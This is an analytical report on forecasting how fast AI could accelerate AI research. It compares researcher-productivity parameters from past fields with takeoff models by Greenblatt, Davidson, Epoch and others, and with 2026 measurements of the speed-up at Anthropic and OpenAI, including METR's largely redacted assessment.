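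Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. More generally, effective research effort could grow in proportion to A^c, where A is training efficiency and c measures how much gains in it contribute to research. The condition for self-accelerating progress becomes r × c > 1, so r must exceed 2 if c is 0.5, but only 0.5 if c is 2.

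One reason to expect a high c, according to Chan and colleagues, is that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Estimates of r based only on training are probably too low, because they leave out efficiency gains in running models. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware accounts for some of this.

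With compute fixed, r could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.3, which OpenAI's growth rates imply, to 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range. Better data on staff and efficiency would narrow this range only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how much past progress depended on more chips.

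## How are past estimates turned into a prior for AI-driven acceleration?

Estimates of λ, β and r come from research done by people. To turn them into a prior for AI, forecasters first have to express AI's contribution in the same terms, as extra or faster researchers. They then work out how much faster progress becomes, allow for problems getting harder, and add the progress that comes from training models with more computing power. Forecasters who agree about the history can still produce forecasts that differ several-fold.

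### From a productivity claim to research effort

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff it had surveyed thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that this could mean a fourfold serial speed-up, or four times as much parallel labour, which would help much less. The staff might also have meant that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That implies a smaller gain if they did some of the work only because AI made it easy.

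For a serial speed-up, Greenblatt uses the formula that Kwa later borrowed:

rate of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour is the speed at which the staff work and compute is what they have for experiments. The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff and experiments both ran four times as fast would simply do its research four times as fast. If compute stays fixed, a fourfold serial speed-up makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. The split between 0.55 and 0.45 is Greenblatt's judgement, and he considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

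Adding researchers requires one more step in the calculation, to account for duplicated work. With λ = 0.4, near the middle of the range that past influxes of researchers support, four times as many people provide 4^0.4, or about 1.7, times the effort. Greenblatt's formula then gives software progress that is only 1.4 times as fast.

This last step may count the effect of scarce equipment twice. If λ comes from a field where equipment did not keep pace with staff, it already includes that effect, and applying the exponent of 0.55 as well would make the answer too low.

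### From software progress to AI progress

Companies also improve their models by using more training compute, and faster researchers do not make that compute grow faster. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to training compute. A fourfold serial speed-up, which makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, therefore makes overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3). To double the pace of AI progress, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes a serial speed-up of 5.3.

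The two-thirds share for software looks high next to measured growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency three- to tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, this implies that software accounts for between 42 and 60 per cent of progress. At 42 per cent, doubling AI progress would require a serial speed-up of about 9.

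Other forecasters also put the requirement higher than 5.3. According to Redwood Research, the required serial speed-up is about 8 in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which has a similar structure but different constants. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 if the starting point is the survey's figure of four. In Greenblatt's formula, a serial speed-up of 40 would make AI progress more than five times as fast. He suspects that Anthropic either has a very different model or does not mean a serial speed-up by "uplift".

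The table below shows the effect of a fourfold increase in labour at each step. The ranges in brackets use a λ of 0.2 to 0.8, a labour exponent of 0.3 to 0.7 and a software share of 42 to 67 per cent.

| | Staff work 4 times as fast | 4 times as many staff |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent serial speed-up | 4 | 1.7 (1.3 to 3.0) |
| Software progress | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.6) | 1.4 (1.1 to 2.2) |
| AI progress overall | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.1) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.8) |

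These ranges are wide because they combine all the lowest values and all the highest ones, which are unlikely to occur together. Forecasters usually run a Monte Carlo simulation instead, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain parameter, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. They should not draw λ and β independently, because the historical record constrains their ratio, r. For example, drawing λ = 0.8 and β = 0.1 would imply an r of 8, about twice the highest estimate for any kind of software. It is safer to draw λ and r and calculate β from them.

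### Letting difficulty rise

The figures so far apply only at the moment when the speed-up begins. As problems get harder, the gain shrinks unless AI keeps improving. Suppose software efficiency would have tripled every year anyway, and that AI makes progress 2.1 times as fast and then stays equally helpful. The idea production function gives these results:

| β | Speed-up at first | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventual lead |
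|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 26 months |
| 0.48 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 17 months |
| 1.01 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8 months |

The middle value of β is the estimate for the chess program Stockfish, and the highest is the average that Chan and colleagues used for AI research. In every case, most of the speed-up is gone within two years. It fades much faster than in the US economy because software passes through several doublings while economic productivity rises by a few per cent.

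### Starting from the share of tasks

A forecaster who has no measurement of uplift can start from the share of research tasks that AI can do. Tom Davidson took this approach in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He treats software research as a large number of equally important tasks and calculates

research effort = people^(1−f) × AI compute^f

where f is the share of tasks that AI does, and AI compute includes gains from better algorithms. If AI does a quarter of the tasks and AI compute rises tenfold, research effort rises by 10^0.25, or 1.8 times.

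Davidson expected spending on human software researchers to grow by 25 per cent a year and AI compute by about 100 per cent. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks, it adds f × 100 per cent a year to research effort. This exceeds the human contribution once AI does more than a quarter of the tasks. He noted that bottlenecks would raise this threshold.

To choose r, Davidson divided the growth in the efficiency of image-recognition software, 52 per cent a year, by a 20 per cent growth in research spending to get about 2.5. He then halved it to 1.25. Researchers get quick feedback on image recognition, so he expected slower progress towards more general AI, and he thought people were more likely to have measured fields where progress was fast. The size of this correction is a guess, and his simulations allowed r to range from 0.8 to 5. For chips he used 5.2, based on graphics processors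 from 2006 to 2022.

Davidson used a rough calculation to illustrate how quickly AI software could improve under full automation. If 20,000 people double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that doublings would be 100 times harder by the time AI could do all the research, so the next one would take 4 million researcher-years. He also assumed that a company could run 100 million AI researchers by then. He concluded that software would double in about a month, although dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives only about two weeks.

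That calculation ignores duplication. At that level of difficulty, 2 million people would take two years to double software, and 100 million AI researchers are 50 times as many. With λ = 0.4, they would work only 50^0.4, or 4.8, times as fast, so the doubling would take five months.

Davidson's full model includes a penalty for duplication. According to *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, the model applies this penalty to total research output before adding that output to what researchers have already achieved. It therefore discounts faster thinking by AI in the same way as more copies of AI, whereas Greenblatt's formula discounts them separately. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the model's main result as a gap of about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

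### Choosing an exponent for labour, money or computers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI affects automation and economic growth, uses an exponent for research spending instead of the number of researchers. It multiplies the λ of about 0.4 for Stockfish by 0.35, assuming that 1 per cent more spending buys only 0.35 per cent more research labour. With the resulting exponent of 0.14, doubling the research budget makes progress only 10 per cent faster, while doubling the number of researchers would make it 32 per cent faster. For β, the model divides 0.4 by an r of 1.25 to get 0.32.

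Its parameter table instead lists 0.0625 as the default exponent for software spending. This appears to be the low end of the range, entered by mistake, because the text gives 0.25 as the low value for both factors and 0.25 × 0.25 is 0.0625. The model's other constants fit an exponent of 0.14.

The exponent of 0.14 would be far too low for AI researchers. Extra money buys little human labour partly because it raises researchers' pay. Copies of a model draw no salary, although a company that runs more of them may have to pay more for chips. The 0.4 is also less certain than it looks, because *GATE* describes it as a value for human labour, but Erdil and colleagues estimated it from the number of test games that computers played.

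Besiroglu and colleagues estimated separate exponents for people and computers by comparing computer vision models from 2012 to 2021. For each model, they considered its performance, the computing power it used, and the research team's ability, which they inferred from publication records. Across the two tasks they studied, the exponent was 0.15 to 0.18 for computing and 0.28 to 0.30 for human ability. These exponents imply that research teams would spend more than a third of their budget on computing if they spent efficiently. In most US science and engineering, equipment takes less than 20 per cent of the budget.

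They then asked what would happen if all US research came to depend this much on computers. A growing economy can keep buying more computers, even when its population grows slowly. Better technology raises output, part of which pays for more computers, which in turn speed up research. In their model

productivity growth = population growth × (capital exponent + 0.4) ÷ (0.5 − capital exponent)

where 0.4 is the exponent for labour. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, raising the capital exponent from 0.1 to 0.2 raises productivity growth from 1.25 to 2 per cent. Their own estimates give 2.1 to 2.4 per cent, or 1.7 to 2 times the US average since 1948. In this model AI remains a tool that people use, so the result is a prior for widespread adoption of deep learning in science and says little about AI that replaces scientists.

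### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider AI that replaces human researchers. They assume that AI's research effort, after matching that of all human researchers, grows fivefold every year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total. Using a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, they conclude that the decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at today's rate.

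Solving their equation for different values of λ, with r fixed at 0.31, shows how much this depends on duplication:

| λ | β | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 175 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 279 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 310 |

An exact solution using their values gives 279 years, slightly less than they report. The claim that AI would produce at least a century of progress in a decade holds for any λ above about 0.27, which covers most but not all of the plausible range.

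The shape of the equation matters even more than λ. No field has ever increased its research effort ten-million-fold, so the calculation extends a curve far beyond the data. With λ = 0.75, an increase of that size would at first make progress 178,000 times as fast. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a logarithmic curve that fits today's data equally well and has the same slope at today's level of effort. This curve flattens out as researchers run short of work they can do in parallel, so the same increase makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before difficulty rises.

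They also consider physical work that AI cannot do. If thinking accounts for 70 per cent of research effort and the physical work stays fixed, a tenfold speed-up takes 3.7 times as much AI effort as it otherwise would. If AI effort does grow fivefold a year, less than a year of growth would make up the difference.

### When would acceleration sustain itself?

As software improves, so does the AI that helps to write it. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. Progress accelerates if

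r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of software progress) > 1

They set r at 1 because estimates suggest that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. To link software to capability, they used the finding that models gain about 6.5 ECI points whenever training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One ECI point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5). At r = 1, research effort has to rise as fast as efficiency to prevent a slowdown, so acceleration sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort.

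They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, the gain per point is ln 4 ÷ 16, or 0.087.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough, and fairly small changes to it can reverse the result. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to a different model. They think the survey figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, and labour is only part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the gain falls from 9 to about 5 per cent per point.

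On the other hand, the threshold may be too high. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, in line with one recent estimate, while research effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. The original estimate of 9 per cent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 5 per cent would not.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful. Suppose the first 10 of the 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive, and the last 6 raised that to 4 times. The recent gain would then be 16 per cent per point, just above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

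They also describe a way to estimate the gain without a survey. Older research suggests that a rise of one ECI point is worth as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the gain in research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. For the gain to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be about half if the percentage is 30, and all of research spending if it is 15. AI companies do not publish this share, which makes it one of the most useful figures they could release.

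### Why the answers differ

The table shows the initial speedup in research under each model if the model's main input rises tenfold and everything else stays the same.

| Model | What rises tenfold | Exponent | Initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report*, without duplication | AI researchers, after full automation | 1 | 10 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Research effort | 0.75 | 5.6 |
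| Redwood Research | Speed of all staff | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| *GATE*, before adjusting for money | Researchers | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Ability of research teams | 0.28 to 0.30 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| *GATE* | Research spending | 0.14 | 1.4 |

Much of the sevenfold spread arises because the models measure different inputs. A forecaster who applied the exponent for money to AI researchers, or the exponent for faster staff to extra copies of an AI, would get a badly wrong answer even if the estimate itself was sound.

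For the first year or so, the most important question is whether AI acts more like extra researchers or faster researchers. In Greenblatt's formula with λ = 0.4, ten times as many researchers make software progress 1.7 times as fast, while researchers who work ten times as fast make it 3.5 times as fast. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the multiplier for extra researchers from 1.3 to 2.8, while raising the labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 increases it only from 1.3 to 1.9.

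Over longer periods, r matters most, and its value depends on which past field the forecaster chooses. If research effort grew tenfold every year, output would eventually grow about 18-fold a year with Davidson's r of 1.25 for software, but only about twofold with the r of 0.31 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for the whole economy.

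## How do the priors compare with the speed-up measured inside AI companies?

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released data that forecasters can compare with their priors. In the most important estimate, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had before October 2025. That is faster than many forecasters expected. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI.

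### What forecasters expected

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions, estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Progress would count as tripled if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines training compute with better algorithms, so it quadruples when a company doubles its compute and halves the compute its algorithms need.

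The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. When they were told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly moved. The experts thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The sample was tiny, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently from others.

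Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula estimates how much AI progress accelerates when researchers work faster, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try those models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. However, AI companies give it free use of their models.

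Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it did not want to help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the argument.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and someone can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

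The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

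The estimate also falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 may be too low.

The data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model, and no lasting change in pace. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that unlikely. But dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A company gets the jump from moving to a larger model only once, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's figure.

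Anthropic's estimates had been close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These figures come largely from the same internal data, so they don't independently support the doubling.

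### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026, but they said this was substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the figure. Anthropic employees disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

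The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests a cause for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models that has little to do with AI assistance. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

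This is a good explanation of how the acceleration began, and it is compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's claim about what sustained the faster pace a year later, and the public evidence cannot show which is right. The two explanations imply different patterns of progress. A switch to a new training method should speed up progress once, after which the pace holds steady, whereas AI that keeps getting more useful to researchers should make progress speed up further.

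The 2024 acceleration also affects the comparison with the 2025 forecasts, whose baseline began in 2018. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. According to nostalgebraist, each company sped up only once, so Anthropic is probably now moving a little over twice as fast as the industry did before 2024. That is short of the threefold pace in the forecasting question, which would also have to last for two years. If Anthropic had instead shared in the 2024 acceleration and then doubled its pace again, it would now be moving almost four times as fast as the industry did before 2024.

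### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to find how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. Training compute did not grow faster than before, so faster algorithmic progress must account for the whole acceleration in capability. Cotra calculates that algorithmic progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

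If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, each has an exponent of 0.5, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. These are serial speed-ups, meaning that each researcher works faster, so 4 to 9 times as many staff would not be enough.

As research gets harder, researchers must keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace of progress, which raises the required speed-up further. Cotra thinks it may now have to be about 10x, after several months of faster progress.

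The idea production function shows how quickly the requirement grows. Suppose that software efficiency would otherwise have tripled every year, and that AI holds progress at 2.5 times that rate purely by speeding up labour:

| β | Labour speed-up needed at first | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| 0.48 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 1.01 | 6 | 33 | 174 |

Cotra's figure of 10 fits the lower values of β and a period of up to six months. With the β of 1.01 that Chan, Winter and colleagues used for AI research, AI would have had to make researchers 174 times as fast to sustain the pace for a year. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that. Either problems get harder more slowly than a β of 1.01 implies, or AI was not the main cause of the pace for the whole year, or experiment compute also grew faster.

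### What Anthropic's staff report

Employees' estimates of their own speed-up have risen quickly. An Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes with a new model, gave a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. The figure was about 4 for Mythos Preview by April 2026 and about 12 for the best internal model by October.

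The last figure is close to Cotra's 10, but it is very weak evidence. According to Brinsa, it is an average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In METR's first developer trial, programmers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

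Even if the staff are right about their own work, the effect on the company depends on what they mean. If everyone works 12 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula gives AI progress 2.9 times as fast, before allowing for rising difficulty. If AI is like having 12 times as many staff, and λ is 0.4, the formula gives 1.5 times. METR's estimate of 2 is between these, so we can't tell from the polls which interpretation is better.

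### The role of experiment compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

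On this account, labour contributes 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent. Applying that split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, 36 per cent to compute and 20 per cent to everything else.

The required speed-up changes even more. With experiment compute fixed, researchers must be 5.3 times as productive to make software progress 2.5 times as fast. If compute grows to match, they need to be only 2.5 times as productive, which is also the uplift Kwa estimated in July from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code.

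Tadepalli infers this from what a company ought to do, not from data on what Anthropic did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute may still have grown faster. Some interviews support the idea. One researcher told METR that code no longer held the work back, and that only ideas and compute did. But a researcher short of compute might say this even if the company had not recently added any.

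Tadepalli also works out what would restore AI's share to 80 per cent. He assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last, which is probably wrong, because Anthropic must either buy more chips or take them from training and customers. AI's share would reach 80 per cent if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute. But if labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the share stays below 75 per cent even when the cost rises fourfold. Slow adjustment could also restore the share to 80 per cent, but only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the worthwhile increase in compute after a full year. A much larger labour exponent, around 0.9, would also support METR's case, but he rejects it because Epoch AI estimates that companies spend more on research compute than on staff.

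METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with both the productivity gain and the extra compute, since the company would have had neither without AI. But Anthropic may have added compute anyway. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which pays for more chips. Compute bought with that money would be a separate cause, and METR's 80 per cent would then be too high.

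The distinction matters most for forecasts about a company that cannot get more chips, because it would keep only the part of the acceleration that comes from labour.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports that median AI use among its research staff, measured by the amount of text agents produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September, agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by a human researcher.

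Adding the agents' three days to the researcher's one gives four times as much labour. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast if the agents are like extra staff and 1.8 times as fast if they are like faster staff. Unless OpenAI also expanded its experiments, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because agents mostly work alongside people on separate tasks.

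OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who contribute code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as coding and experimentation, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

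The agents' performance in the November figures was uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Agents can also be expensive. Some of the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would be almost $6 million over 250 working days. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

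OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) separates inputs, such as agent use, from outputs, which include lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Of these outputs, only the ECI measures roughly what METR measured at Anthropic. Lines of code and experiments can increase a lot while models improve at the old rate, for instance if code becomes easier to produce and researchers use it to test weaker ideas.

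*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to question how much benchmarks reveal about real research. Extrapolating from index scores suggests that the best models in September could complete tasks about 27 hours long with 80 per cent reliability. In OpenAI's records of real work, the equivalent length is about 12 minutes. The true gap may be smaller, because some real tasks may be impossible for anyone and the extrapolation is uncertain. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a doubling on well-specified tasks means a doubling in everything researchers need.

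### Which priors fit the results

How well a prior fits depends on what AI added and on what happened to experiment compute. The table uses Greenblatt's formula, with λ = 0.4 for extra staff, to show how much labour would have to rise to produce a given acceleration. The table does not account for rising difficulty.

| Overall progress due to AI | Faster staff, same compute | More staff, same compute | Faster staff, compute to match | More staff, compute to match |
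|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.0 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.8 times | 4.2 | 36 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 5.3 | 64 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 times | 12 | 545 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

In the second row, AI causes 80 per cent of a doubling. With compute fixed, that requires either staff who work about four times as fast, as Anthropic's employees reported in April, or 36 times as many staff. If compute grew to match, about three times as many staff would be enough. So METR's estimate is hard to explain if AI only added parallel labour, but easy to explain if experiments expanded too.

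Priors that AI would have very little effect now look less plausible. The gains of 3 to 9 per cent that established researchers got from email or the Kinect were a poor guide to the effect of a series of AI tools at one company. Greenblatt's range for 2026 also looks too low, although its upper end matches the figure of 1.3 that would not have surprised METR.

METR's central estimate is also evidence against a severe compute bottleneck, if growth in experiment compute did not speed up. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the rate of software progress. Overall AI progress would be at most 1.7 times as fast, so a speed-up of 1.8 or 2 would be impossible. But if Tadepalli is right about compute, Anthropic relieved the bottleneck by running more experiments, and σ could still be low.

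The results are much weaker evidence about r, which determines whether progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. One rough test uses a condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived, under which each ECI point must add at least 15 per cent to research effort if r is 1. In dprkay's graph, Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points a year, so it would have gained about 14 points between the April and October reports from staff. If the productivity multiplier really rose from 4 to 12, each point added about 8 per cent. That is below the threshold for an r of 1 but just above the 7 per cent needed if r is 2.1. Since the two reports used different methods and neither is reliable, this test can't determine r.

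In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) emphasises METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that finding is redacted.

Priors for full automation remain untested, because the speed-up so far comes from people working with AI, while forecasts such as Davidson's are about what happens once people are no longer needed. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

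More data could soon reduce the uncertainty about some of these questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute, and includes a first snapshot from Anthropic. To test Tadepalli's argument, economists would need to know how experiment compute changed between 2025 and 2026, which a single snapshot cannot show. They will also need new benchmarks, because *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

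## Where does the comparison between past research and AI break down?

A forecaster who applies λ or r from past fields to AI assumes that AI labour affects progress in the same way as human labour, and that the exponents still hold when research effort grows far faster than it ever has. Both assumptions are doubtful, but some of the reasons for doubt suggest progress would be faster than forecast, and others suggest it would be slower.

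### Copies instead of colleagues

Much of what holds back a growing human field does not apply to AI. Copies of a model don't need the years of training that human recruits do, and they are all equally able. Trammell therefore expects automation to cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. He adds that AI researchers will presumably not leave to found a competitor, and some growth models suggest that preventing such departures would help technology advance much faster. These differences suggest that a λ estimated from people is too low for AI.

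Shared mistakes, by contrast, make additional AI copies less useful. Suppose each researcher has a 50 per cent chance of overlooking a promising idea. The chance that all of them miss it is about one in a thousand for ten people who think independently, but one in two for ten copies that think exactly alike. Trammell calls this a severe limitation today, but he expects companies to train copies differently and eventually to build AI teams that are more diverse than human ones. Until someone measures λ for AI agents, the best response is to widen the range of 0.2 to 0.8 in both directions.

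### Researchers better than any human

Headcounts cannot show what happens when researchers become more able than anyone who has worked in the field. One workaround is to treat an increase in ability as equivalent to an increase in staff. Suppose a modest improvement in ability helps as much as tripling the staff. At λ = 0.4, that makes progress about 1.55 times as fast. If every further improvement of the same size helps equally, six of them make progress about 14 times as fast, the same as multiplying the staff by 729.

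The comparison is weakest in assuming that each step helps as much as the last. Later steps might help more, because a researcher who had absorbed every published paper could easily make discoveries that no number of ordinary people would notice. They might help less if experiments limit the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill point out that the direction of the effect on r is unclear. High returns to intelligence would raise r. But if intelligence is also the output that forecasters care about, r would be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

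*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason why capability gains alone might not sustain an acceleration. In its model, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research capacity above

ceiling = human researchers × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where α measures how much of the work AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A more capable AI raises this ceiling but adds no AI researchers. Only gains in efficiency do that, by letting the same chips run more copies, so they play the role that population growth plays in models of human research. Without them the AI workforce stays fixed, and a fixed workforce cannot keep up exponential progress as problems get harder. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a more capable AI also does its existing tasks better.

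### A tenfold rise within a year

US research effort has grown by about 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s, a rate at which it takes 55 years to grow tenfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that under full automation, today's efficiency gains alone would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. It compares this with the seven decades it says the US research workforce took to grow 100-fold, though at 4.3 per cent a year that would take more than a century.

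The AI workforce would also start out much larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher one working day. That output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

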